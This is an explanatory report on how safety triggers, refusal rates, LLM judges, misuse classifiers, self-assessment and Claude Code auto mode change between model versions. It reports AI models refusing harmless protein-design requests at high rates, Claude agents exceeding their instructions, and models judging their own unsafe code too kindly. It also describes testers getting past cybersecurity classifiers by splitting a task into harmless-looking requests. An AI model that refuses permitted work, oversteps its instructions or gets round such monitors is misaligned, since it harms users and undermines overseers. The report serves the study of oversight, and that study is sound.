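Two model versions can rank cases in a fairly similar order and still differ on how many are bad enough to act on. On 57 papers, the percentiles from Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 had a rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Yet Opus 4.6 accepted 58% of those papers and Opus 5.5 accepted 14%. Human reviewers gave a 3 or 4 in 30% of their reviews of the same papers, so by that standard Opus 4.6 was far too lenient and Opus 5.5 too strict.

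A fixed cut-off can fail when a new model version changes the percentile a paper needs for a given score, or when it places the same papers at different percentiles. Opus 4.6 gave a 3 to any paper it placed above about the 42nd percentile, while Opus 5.5 required about the 52nd. The two Gemini versions used nearly the same threshold, around the 60th percentile, but the newer one placed the typical paper at 56.5 instead of 75.

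Guo let each version accept the top 30% of papers by its own percentiles. The two Opus versions then agreed on an average of 46.5 of 56 papers across different ways of breaking ties. Using the original ratings, they had agreed on 32, about as many as expected by chance.

A rule of this kind fixes the size of the queue but not which cases are in it. Each Opus version selected 17 papers, and the two selections had 12.3 in common on average, so an upgrade would replace more than a quarter of the selection. The rule also did not bring either version measurably closer to human judgements. Another drawback in a safety queue is that the rule would send the same share of cases to reviewers during an emergency as on a quiet day.

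Some product lines did not preserve the order either.

| Versions compared | Papers | Change in acceptance | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and 5.5 | 57 | −44 points | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 60 | −55 points | 0.77 |
| Same Gemini versions, smaller set | 24 | −71 points | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-6.1 Terra | 24 | 0 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna | 24 | 0 | 0.10 |

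A team that tracked only acceptance would have concluded that the Luna upgrade changed nothing, although the two versions' rankings of the papers barely agreed. With only 24 papers, these correlations are rough, as the two Gemini rows show. Two runs of the same Opus version correlated at 0.87 or more.

Agreement between versions does not prove that either is right. The conference announces its decisions on 16 December 2026, and Guo has registered tests of whether the models' rankings predict them. Peer review is a different task from spotting dangerous conversations, so safety scores may shift by different amounts between versions.

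### When a new judge loses the ability to discriminate

Developers and researchers often use one AI model, called a judge, to score the work of another. Guo cites an audit of essay scoring by Sunkavalli in which the judge's severity shifted in all five version comparisons. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, explain why an average shift is a poor description of what an upgrade does. They treat a judge's score as:

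score = *g*(*w* · *z* + *b*)

Here *z* stands for the judge's assessments of a case on several criteria, *w* for the weight it gives each criterion, and *b* for its general leniency. The function *g* converts the result to the scoring scale. If only *b* changes, all scores shift in the same direction, and recalibrating them corrects the problem. If *w* changes, some cases change rank, and no adjustment of the old scores can recover the new order. If *g* becomes nearly flat, different cases get the same score, and recalibration can't separate them.

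Zhang and Yang compared two versions of each of three models on fixed research proposals. Qwen 3.6 scored proposals more leniently than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Most of this difference was an overall shift in scores, but 37% of the proposals in the top-scoring 30% still changed. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on a constructed test set, but the difference was much smaller on ordinary proposals and could have been zero. A test set made of clear-cut cases can therefore exaggerate how much a real queue will change.

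Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. A trigger would send a person nearly every proposal if its threshold were just below that score, and almost none if it were just above. The average score had moved by less than half a standard deviation, which looks like mild leniency. The judge's explanations would not have revealed the problem, because they were still specific to each proposal. When asked only to list defects, the model found more in flawed proposals than in sound ones. It also continued to distinguish sound work from flawed work when it reviewed computer code, so a judge that passes a test on one kind of case may fail on another.

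Some upgrades change much less. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 as judges to rank AI systems, and the two rankings differed on the order of roughly 5 of 45 pairs. On a re-run, each version also changed 3.6% to 5.2% of its own individual verdicts.

### From refusing to partly answering

A trigger based on refusals has no threshold to recalibrate, so it depends entirely on when the model declines. OpenAI deliberately changed when its model declines by training GPT-5 to give safe completions. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that earlier models learned to answer fully or refuse outright, depending on what the user seemed to intend. For example, OpenAI's o3 gave full technical details for igniting a pyrotechnic compound when the question sounded like an engineering exercise, but refused when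 asked for the same information more bluntly.

Safe-completion training judges the answer instead of the user's intent. In the first stage, the model learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a high-level answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that offers an explanation and alternatives. In the second stage, it receives a reward *r* for each answer:

*r* = *h* × *s*

Both helpfulness *h* and safety *s* run from 0 to 1. Suppose a full answer to a risky question has a helpfulness of 0.9 and a safety of 0, so it earns nothing. A flat refusal is perfectly safe but has a helpfulness of only 0.1, so it earns 0.1. A safe partial answer with a helpfulness of 0.6 earns 0.6, so the model learns to give that kind of answer.

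Yuan and colleagues tested safe completion on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. GPT-5 gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 on malicious ones. The two models differ in many other ways, so the researchers also trained a pair that differed only in the safety method. In that pair, safe completion improved safety on ambiguous requests and left it about the same on malicious ones. Human reviewers who compared the pair's answers found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of cases and the other model more helpful in 30%.

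Unsafe answers also became less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's.

In the controlled comparison, helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, by more than one point on a four-point scale whose lowest score includes flat refusals. Many flat refusals must have become other kinds of response, on the requests a reviewer would most want to see. Suppose an older model refuses 90 of every 100 requests that need human review, and its successor gives safe partial answers to 40 of those 90. The sensitivity of a trigger based only on refusals would fall from 90% to 50%, even though the requests are the same.

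Others besides OpenAI are also moving away from bare refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of training research that replaces them with explanations and safer alternatives. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 discusses why a request is a problem, instead of flatly declining it, more often than Opus 4.8 did.

### Refusal rates from version to version

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) made the clearest comparison across versions in *RefusalBench*, giving 19 models the same 141 requests about protein design. A third of the requests concerned harmless human proteins, a third dangerous germs such as tuberculosis, and a third toxins and the most tightly controlled germs. Anthropic publishes its own rates in system cards, the reports that accompany its new models, and *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* quotes one of them. Only figures in the same row of the table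 come from the same test.

| Harmless requests refused | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Protein design, Weidener and colleagues | Opus 4.5: 32.9% | Opus 4.6: 33.3% |
| Protein design, Weidener and colleagues | Opus 4.6: 33.3% | Opus 4.7: 76.6% |
| Sensitive topics, Opus 4.5 system card | Opus 4.1: 0.13% | Opus 4.5: 0.23% |
| Sensitive topics, Opus 5 system card, developer access | Opus 4.8: 0.35% | Opus 5: 0.09% |
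| Sensitive topics, Opus 5 system card, Claude's own website | Opus 4.8: 0.55% | Opus 5: 0.47% |

Opus 4.7 began refusing 23 requests that Opus 4.6 had usually answered, and 21 of them were harmless. All three versions already refused every request in the most dangerous group. Suppose 1% of a laboratory service's requests resemble that group, the rest resemble the harmless group, and a trigger sends every refusal to a person. Upgrading from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 would raise the share of requests sent to review from 34% to 77%, but reviewers would receive no more dangerous requests than before. Precision, the share of reviewed requests that are dangerous, would fall from 2.9% to 1.3%.

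The cause may have been a filter rather than the model itself. Weidener and colleagues gave 99.8% of the Claude refusals the same reason code, and they interpret these refusals as the work of a standard filter. A trigger would behave the same way whether Anthropic had changed the model or the filter. A developer can also retune a classifier without renaming the model, and *BioTIER* (2026) found that when models of the same name were tested in May and again in July, they differed on whether they refused some biology questions.

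Opus 4.5's refusal rate on harmless requests was about 140 times as high in the protein test as in Anthropic's test. A published rate is therefore a poor guide to how often a model will refuse a team's own requests. Switching developers can change the refusal rate even more than upgrading, since GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of the harmless protein requests and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 3.8%.

Anthropic warns that it updates its tests between system cards, so rates from different cards are not comparable either. The share of harmful requests that Claude handled safely was 97.27% for Opus 4 and 98.76% for Opus 4.1 in Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*. It was 99.78% for Opus 4.5 in that model's card, then 97.46% for Opus 4.8 in the Opus 5 card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 introduced harder tests, so the drop may not mean that Claude handled harmful requests less safely.

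Refusals increase in some newer models and decrease in others. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found substantially fewer refusals in newer GPT and Claude models than in their predecessors, but more in a newer Qwen model. Anthropic reports that in cybersecurity tests of its coding product, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused harmless ones more often.

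A team's own settings can also change the refusal rate. Weidener and colleagues tried different standing instructions on five models. The refusal rates of the two Claude models varied by at most 6.7 percentage points, while those of the other three varied by 27 to 87. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) describes a model that refused to rate a pseudo-scientific claim in all fifteen runs through one interface. When the researchers used the same version through its programming interface, it scored the claim every time.

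### How to tell that a model has refused

The simplest way to detect a refusal is to read the field in which the developer's system reports it. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that this field records refusals by the safety classifier, while a refusal written by the model itself arrives as ordinary text. A trigger that reads only the field misses the second kind. However, Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*, written in June 2026, says that both kinds set the field, so a team needs to test whether it does.

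The field can also change or disappear before it reaches the trigger. In September 2025, Anthropic's refusals did not yet include a policy area. The area can still be blank, and Anthropic warns developers not to build rules on the accompanying explanation because its wording may change. A refusal also counts as a successful response, so error monitoring does not detect it. In Anthropic's service for running agents, a refused turn can be labeled as a normal ending. Testing software from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) relabels the same refusal as "content_filter". *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes a test in which the switch to another model after a flag was recorded in a separate log, not in the response.

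Searching answers for phrases such as "I can't help with that" works with any model and catches refusals that the model writes. Weidener and colleagues searched the first 600 characters of each answer this way and compared the results with the verdicts of three AI judges. The methods agreed on 146 of 150 answers, and the phrase search missed the other four, which were hedged refusals. That is a good result for the models of May 2026, but the same list of phrases could miss refusals from a successor that opens with an explanation instead of an apology.

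An AI judge can recognise a refusal in any wording and can also identify partial answers, which a simple count of refusals leaves out. In the protein test, 15.8% of all answers addressed the request but omitted substantial parts. Weidener and colleagues used three judges, so they could also see where the verdicts were uncertain. All three disagreed on 2% of answers, nearly always about the kind of refusal.

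But a judge is a model too, and its developer will eventually replace it. If the measured refusal rate then changes, the cause could be the judge or the model it evaluates. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes telling the two causes apart by regularly giving the judge a fixed set of answers that people have already labelled, much as Pinterest checks its labelling.

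## Claude Fable 5: one model whose flag rate kept changing

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and then replaced its safety classifiers more than once under the same model name. Each replacement changed which requests fell back to a less capable model. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers to vetted organisations with some safeguards lifted. The classifiers therefore account for most of the difference between the two products.

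| Date in 2026 | Change | Effect on flags |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 launches and blocks nearly all biology requests | Fallbacks in under 5% of sessions |
| 11 June | A classifier takes over the restrictions on AI research | A new kind of flag |
| 12 June | Anthropic suspends the model | No flags at all |
| 1 July | The model returns with a stricter cybersecurity classifier | More flags on harmless coding requests |
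| 7 August | Anthropic retrains the biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 launches with new cybersecurity rules and classifiers | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per coding session |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 launches, with wider access to Mythos | Probably fewer flags from users who qualify for Mythos |

### The first three weeks

At launch, the classifiers flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (here, extracting a model's abilities to train a competitor). Anthropic sent these requests to Claude Opus 4.8 instead and told the user. In its early data, these fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions, but that is an average over all users, and a hospital would have seen a far higher rate than a company that used the model only to write advertisements.

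Another kind of flag appeared two days later, on 11 June. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with some restrictions on AI research that altered the model's behaviour without telling the user. It then switched to a classifier like the ones for the other areas, according to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Requests that had previously produced no flag could now produce one. Anthropic revised the model's system card the same day.

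The next day, the US government put export controls on both models. It had learned that Amazon researchers could get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended the models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a classifier that, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic warned that the classifier would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not estimate how much more often.

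A company that set a review threshold in June would have based it on three days of data. When the model came back, Anthropic no longer used the set of classifiers that had produced that data.

### The safety margin

Anthropic had deliberately made the classifiers too strict by giving Fable 5 a much larger safety margin than any earlier launch. A safety margin is a band of probably harmless requests that a classifier blocks anyway so that fewer harmful ones get through. With Fable 5's margin, a request had to look very clearly safe to avoid being blocked.

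Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. It wants to block prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and high-risk dual uses, such as penetration testing, which can be a legitimate security check or a break-in. The margin includes much of the third category, low-risk dual use, such as finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find. The margin also includes some of the fourth category, benign uses such as debugging, which Anthropic would prefer to allow.

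A hypothetical classifier shows why the margin might need to be wide. Suppose it scores requests from 0 to 100 and blocks everything above a threshold. Harmful requests score 80 on average with a standard deviation of 10, harmless ones score 40 with a standard deviation of 15, and both sets of scores roughly follow a bell curve. Some attackers disguise their requests, which lowers the average harmful score to 70. In the last row of the table, a better classifier halves the spread of the harmful scores.

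| Classifier | Harmful requests caught | Disguised harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, threshold 70 | 84% | 50% | 2.3% |
| Original, threshold 60 | 98% | 84% | 9.1% |
| Better, threshold 70 | 98% | 50% | 2.3% |

Lowering the threshold from 70 to 60 catches most of the harmful requests that were getting through, but blocks four times as many harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage a missed request could do, which depends on the model's capabilities. The better classifier catches 98% without the extra false positives, so research can make a narrower margin acceptable. But it still misses half of the disguised requests, so a developer also has to make a classifier harder to fool before narrowing the margin.

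Anthropic has changed its margins for both reasons. It gave Fable 5.1 a wider cybersecurity margin because the model is better at hacking, according to Anthropic's system card. In August it narrowed the biology margin because the classifier had become better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones. A customer's flag count can therefore rise because the model has become more capable, or fall because Anthropic has improved the classifier, even if the customer's users do nothing differently.

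### The case for a wide margin and the complaints

Anthropic's main argument for the wide margin is its estimate that waiting for more precise biology classifiers would have delayed general access by weeks or months. It also judged that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and that such a person could disguise the work as ordinary research. A false positive does much less harm, because the user still gets an answer from an Opus model.

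A wide margin can also limit the harm from an attack that only partly succeeds. Anthropic tested the Amazon findings and found that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It concluded that the technique had reached only requests inside the margin, which were unlikely to be dangerous. By that account, the margin had worked as intended, but it did not prevent the export controls, and Anthropic still made the classifier stricter.

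Anthropic said it expected legitimate biology users to be frustrated, but some of the strongest public criticism concerned AI research. Fortune (2026) quotes a critic who argued that concentrating these capabilities slows scientific progress and is "net negative for humanity". Interconnects welcomed the move from silent changes to a classifier but said it did not fully restore trust. A more accurate classifier would do little for critics who object to the restriction itself. Others were enthusiastic about the model, including Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school. He did not focus on the restrictions and found that Fable 5 outperformed nearly every other public model by a considerable margin.

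A wide margin causes a further problem for a customer that sends every fallback to a reviewer. The classifier's threshold reflects the small harm of giving a user a weaker answer. The customer also pays for a reviewer's time on each false positive, so a threshold that makes sense for Anthropic may be far too low for the customer's review queue. Reviewers also need to know that a fallback may mean only that a request did not look clearly safe, which is weak evidence against the person who sent it.

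### From 1,000 fallbacks a day to 150

For the August update, Anthropic rewrote the rules that its biology classifier learns from and added detailed exceptions for harmless uses. It consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. Users could expect far fewer fallbacks when they asked about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork.

A hypothetical company reviews every biology fallback and receives 1,000 a day. It also calls in a biosecurity specialist once the day's count passes 500, which happens around noon every day. If the update cuts biology fallbacks by 85%, the company will receive about 150 a day and won't call the specialist unless that number more than triples.

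An attack is easier to spot in the new queue. Suppose a group starts sending 100 dangerous requests a day through the company's service, and both versions of the classifier catch them all. Before the update, the daily count would have risen from 1,000 to 1,100, which could easily pass for a busy day. After it, the count would rise from 150 to 250, an increase of two thirds. That would set off an alert at 200 but not the old one at 500. If the company had also set an alert for unusually low counts, it would have known on the new classifier's first day that something had changed.

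The fall to 150 assumes that the 85% applies to all of the company's fallbacks. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described the drop more narrowly, saying that the classifiers fire 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Questions about research and development in the life sciences still go to an Opus model. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) left out this qualification and reported 85% fewer interventions for "medical or biology questions".

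The company's queue would then depend on who its users are:

| Elementary questions among the original 1,000 | Research questions | Fallbacks after the update | Does the count still pass 500? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 150 | No |
| 600 | 400 | 490 | No |
| 500 | 500 | 575 | Yes |
| 200 | 800 | 830 | Yes |

The same update could stop the alerts at a health-advice service while a drug company kept getting them every day. Neither company could have predicted the effect from the published percentage unless it already knew what kinds of requests were in its queue.

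### Why fixing the model version would not have helped

Developers often fix the model version so that their software keeps using the same model after a new one comes out. This would not have protected the company from the August update, because Anthropic replaced the classifier without changing the model's name from Fable 5, as it had in July. When Fable 5.1 came out, Anthropic said the latest biology safeguards covered both models, so customers who stayed with Fable 5 got them too.

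The fallback model also changed. In June, flagged biology requests went to Opus 4.8, but by August they went to Opus 5. Cybersecurity requests were still going to Opus 4.8 in September. A trigger that recognised fallbacks by finding "Opus 4.8" in the usage record would from then on have missed every biology case while still catching the cybersecurity ones. Its owner could easily have mistaken the drop in biology cases for the improvement Anthropic had announced.

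### Fewer cybersecurity flags, under different rules

Anthropic confirms the 60% fall in cybersecurity interventions that came with Fable 5.1, but describes it in two ways. It says that the new safeguards block 60% fewer false positives, and also that users of Claude Code, its coding product, can expect an average of around 60% fewer interventions per session than under Fable 5's previous safeguards.

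These are different claims, because part of the fall came from a change in the rules. Fable 5.1 is allowed to search source code for vulnerabilities, so some of the flags that disappeared would have been correct under the old policy. A bank that used those flags to learn when its staff were doing this would no longer receive them, and it couldn't get them back by adjusting its own threshold. It would still get flags when someone searched a compiled program for vulnerabilities, since Anthropic considers this more typical of attackers, who often lack the source code.

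Interventions per session can also fall without the total falling. If the bank's programmers began running two and a half times as many sessions, a 60% fall in interventions per session would leave the daily number unchanged.

Fable 5.1's classifiers trigger less often than Fable 5's did at launch but more often than Opus 5's. They work in two stages. A probe, which reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes anything related to cybersecurity to a separate language model. The two verdicts together determine whether to block the conversation. Because the probe reads a particular model's internals, Anthropic presumably has to refit it for each new model, which could change which conversations are flagged even if the rules stayed the same.

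On Anthropic's own test of harmful cybersecurity requests, these classifiers scored as high as the test could measure. Testers at Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours looking for ways around them. In four sessions they obtained a working exploit for a known vulnerability, after splitting the task into requests that each looked defensive, educational or otherwise harmless. A less capable model supplied the critical steps. The classifiers blocked requests that stated the real objective, but Anthropic's policy permitted the separate pieces, so a reviewer who read only flagged requests would presumably never have seen them. Anthropic expects that less capable models could produce comparable results without Fable 5.1's help, so the finding is less worrying for security than for anyone who relies on a queue of flagged requests.

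In November, Anthropic kept strong safeguards on Fable in both biology and cybersecurity, and directed organisations in those fields to the recently expanded programmes through which they can apply for Mythos (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). These programmes can also shrink a review queue. If biologists trigger most of a company's fallbacks and they all move to Mythos, most of the fallbacks stop, even though the biologists are doing the same work and the classifier on Fable has not changed.

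### Flags that go to the customer's own reviewers

Anthropic stored all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, and gave as one reason the need to detect misuse spread over many harmless-looking requests. Many firms in regulated industries found this rule difficult to accept. On 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), the scheme that sends flags to the customer's own reviewers. Under EFS, the customer can keep the stored data in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Wells Fargo says in Anthropic's announcement, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection."

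EFS flags are a different signal from fallbacks. A fallback happens during a conversation and changes which model answers. An EFS flag comes from automated analysis of a rolling window of traffic, can draw on many sessions and accounts, and does not change the model's behaviour. The analysis looks for stolen or leaked credentials and for serious misuse, including attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities. For example, a nurse who asked about a virus in June might have caused a fallback but would not lead to an EFS flag, while a thief who used a stolen account for ordinary programming might set off EFS without causing a fallback. The falls of 85% and 60% therefore do not indicate how many EFS flags a customer will receive.

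Anthropic's announcement contains little else to help a customer plan its staffing, and gives no thresholds, expected number of flags or false-positive rate. According to the announcement, human reviewers add value by confirming real misuse and clearing false positives, so customers should expect some of each. Anthropic's settings largely determine how much the customer has to pay reviewers to read.

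Anthropic designed EFS with more than 100 customers, including large banks and a quarter of the Fortune 100. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* cautions that the feedback came from a self-selected group of large buyers. Many of them already have staff who monitor employees' computer use for signs of fraud or theft. A smaller firm might have to assign the flags to someone who already has another job, and would have more trouble if the number of flags suddenly doubled.

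Anthropic is rolling out EFS gradually. *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, the sign-up page, gives autumn 2026 as the goal for broad availability but does not guarantee access to applicants. Customers can choose separately whether to use their own storage, their own encryption keys and fully automated review. Until EFS is ready, eligible customers can use Fable with zero data retention, so Anthropic does not store their conversations. Anthropic notifies some organisations that they qualify. Without stored conversations, Anthropic cannot look for patterns across these customers' sessions, so the absence of cross-session flags during this period is not evidence that nobody is misusing their accounts.

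Once EFS is running, a customer's staff could use the stored data to check Anthropic's work. They could sample conversations that the system did not flag and estimate how much misuse it misses. But they could not run an old and a new detector on the same conversations unless Anthropic gave them access to both.

OpenAI introduced a similar policy in August 2026, according to The Stack. Similar data storage rules do not make the two companies' flags interchangeable, so a firm that uses models from both would need to find out separately what each developer's system looks for, who reviews the results and how the firm will hear about changes. It would also need a separate threshold for each queue, since either developer can update its detectors independently.

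### How much warning customers received

Anthropic announced its main classifier changes publicly, but seldom in advance. Customers had one day's notice of the stricter classifier in July. Anthropic announced the August update and Fable 5.1 on the day of the change. It warns in its description of the cybersecurity classifiers that they "might change over time" in response to feedback or experience, but does not promise advance notice. The EFS announcement does not promise advance notice of changes to its detectors either.

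Short notice is easier to justify when a classifier becomes stricter. The July classifier closed a known gap, and a longer warning would have meant either keeping the model offline or bringing it back with the gap still open. The August update had been in preparation for several weeks and let more requests through. A week's notice would have given review teams time to reset their alerts, but everyone else would have had another week of unnecessary fallbacks.

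Anthropic has given developers more time to adapt to other changes. With Fable 5.1, it stopped new developer accounts from editing Claude's earlier turns in a conversation while keeping the record of its reasoning, a technique people had used for distillation. The change would disrupt a small number of customers' software, so Anthropic exempted existing accounts until future model releases and published instructions for adapting. An alert that stops firing after a classifier update produces no error message, so affected customers are much less likely to know they need the same help.

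## Triggers that depend on the model being watched

Anthropic replaced Fable 5's classifiers without changing the model. Two of Anthropic's other triggers depend on signals that change whenever the model does. In one, Claude assesses its own conversations for misuse. The other, in the coding product Claude Code, returns a session to the user after a classifier repeatedly blocks Claude's attempted actions.

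### How Claude assesses a conversation

Anthropic has used self-assessment since June 2026. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) explains that the system adds a short instruction after each of Claude's answers, asking Claude to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves, how high a priority it should have for human review, and whether it refused. Claude also gives a one-sentence reason.

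凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese press report on the method, adds that the assessment is hidden from users and stays out of the later conversation. Each night the system groups the flags by organisation, and accounts with several high-risk flags in one day go to Anthropic's safety team.

Claude learned the task from a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which applied the full safety rules and wrote example assessments. Further training rewarded Claude for using the right format, identifying violations correctly and choosing a priority close to the stronger model's.

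### What the 78% measures

On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The stronger classifier is also an AI model working from written instructions, so these figures measure how often two AI systems agree. They equal the true sensitivity and false-positive rate only if the stronger classifier is always right.

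Suppose the stronger classifier catches 80 of every 100 truly harmful conversations, and self-assessment flags 78% of those, or about 62. Self-assessment might also flag any number of the 20 that the stronger classifier missed, so its true sensitivity is between 62% and 82%. The low end is more likely if both systems miss the same things, which is a real possibility because, as 凤凰网 points out, Claude inherits the blind spots of the model that taught it.

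The comparison can also understate the accuracy of self-assessment. If Claude correctly flags a conversation that the stronger classifier missed, the comparison counts the flag as a false positive. To establish the true rates, people would have to read a sample of conversations, including some that neither system flagged.

In the opening example, self-assessment at these rates would flag 78 real cases and 999 harmless ones. This helps explain why Anthropic ranks and groups the flags before anyone reads them.

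### The case for self-assessment

Self-assessment takes little extra computing because the model has just processed the conversation and still has the results in memory. It adds less than 2% to the computing needed to run the model, according to 凤凰网, whereas a separate model that rereads everything can use nearly a quarter as much computing as the system it checks.

Claude can also recognise kinds of misuse that were missing from its training data. When the researchers removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud, Claude caught almost as many of those cases as before. A conventional classifier might need retraining each time a new kind of misuse appears.

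The most persuasive evidence for self-assessment is what it has found in use. Zhang and colleagues report that it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified, and has helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers. In one investigation, it found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse at a single customer, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. These discoveries show that self-assessment adds something to the older tools, but they don't show how much it still misses.

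Zhang and colleagues also argue that the assessments improve as the models do. In a test of four model sizes, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, both at a 1% false-positive rate. The same result means that the trigger's sensitivity depends heavily on which model a customer uses. Applied to the opening example, the figures would give:

| Model | Real cases flagged | Harmless cases flagged | Total flags | Precision |
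|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 96 | 999 | 1,095 | 8.8% |
| Smallest | 16 | 999 | 1,015 | 1.6% |

If a service moved from the largest model to the smallest to save money, the number of flags would fall by only 7%, but they would include only one sixth as many real cases. If it moved the other way, confirmed misuse would appear to rise sixfold even though users' behavior hadn't changed.

The researchers compared the models at the same false-positive rate. In practice, a new model might also flag more harmless conversations, and grouping flags by account would magnify the increase. Suppose an account goes to the safety team after three flags in a day, and a typical harmless account has 20 conversations a day. If each conversation independently has a 1% chance of being flagged, about one such account in 1,000 reaches three flags. If the chance rises to 2%, about seven in 1,000 do.

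### Shared errors

O'Shei (2026) objects in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* that a model misled into giving a harmful answer may still be misled when it assesses that answer. A small separate classifier understands less of the conversation, but it has not been influenced by whatever misled the main model. O'Shei expects companies to combine a model's self-checks with fixed controls that the model cannot override by argument.

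The 78% figure doesn't show how serious this problem is. Suppose the model receives 100 harmful requests, refuses 90 and helps with 10, and self-assessment flags 78 of the 100. If the misses are unrelated to whether the model refused, self-assessment will miss about two of the 10 requests it helped with. If the misjudgement that leads the model to help also leads it not to flag the request, self-assessment could miss all 10 and still flag 78 overall. Claude records whether it refused, so Anthropic could publish separate flagging rates for the requests Claude refused and those it answered.

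There is direct evidence that models judge their own actions too kindly. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate computer code and other actions, either as a follow-up to the model's own work or in a fresh conversation. Models often rated the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared to be their own. A model rated a working piece of code above a faulty one 99% of the time in a fresh conversation, but only 92% of the time when it had written the code in its previous turn. In another test, models were five times as likely to approve code that followed malicious planted instructions when the code appeared to be their own.

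Self-assessment also comes right after the model's own answer, but it mainly judges the user's request, so the bias may be weaker. The models in the experiment also predate the special training Claude now receives. The finding applies more directly when self-assessment flags an AI agent for doing something its user did not authorise, which 凤凰网 says has happened.

The bias also makes upgrades harder to test. Khullar and colleagues found it much weaker, or absent, when models rated work by other models or by people. A replay set of saved conversations contains the old model's answers, so a new model may assess them more accurately than it will assess its own. A better test would have the new model answer the saved requests and then assess its own answers.

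Even after a good test before release, a change in the number of flags is hard to explain, because the model's answers and its assessments change on the same day. If flags rise by 20%, the new model may be answering differently, assessing more strictly or serving different users. A team with a separate classifier can keep the old version running for a few weeks and see whether its flags rise too. Anthropic could do something similar by running the stronger classifier on a random sample of conversations before and after each release, provided it did not replace that classifier at the same time.

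### Auto mode in Claude Code

Claude Code originally asked the user to approve most commands and file changes. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%.

Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers and replaced one prompt in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. They rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is broadly consistent with the experiments on rare targets. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users.

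Auto mode has a classifier check actions in the user's place, and it blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. It works in two stages. A quick filter errs on the side of blocking, and a slower check then reconsiders whatever the filter flagged. Anthropic tested both stages when the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| Error | Test cases | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff's agents | 8.5% | 0.4% |
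| Dangerous actions allowed | 52 real cases of Claude exceeding its instructions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks allowed | 1,000 artificial attempts | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% is based on only 52 cases, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic says that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to.

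When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. The session goes to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. If no user is present, the program stops instead, so a company that leaves agents working overnight would find more unfinished jobs if blocks increased.

The classifier is more independent of Claude than self-assessment is. It sees the user's messages and Claude's actions, but not Claude's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something dangerous. Anthropic can also replace the classifier and the main model separately. Anthropic's *permission modes* lists Sonnet 5 as the current default classifier. If Sonnet 5 is unavailable, Claude Code may use the session's model as the classifier, which brings back the risk of shared errors.

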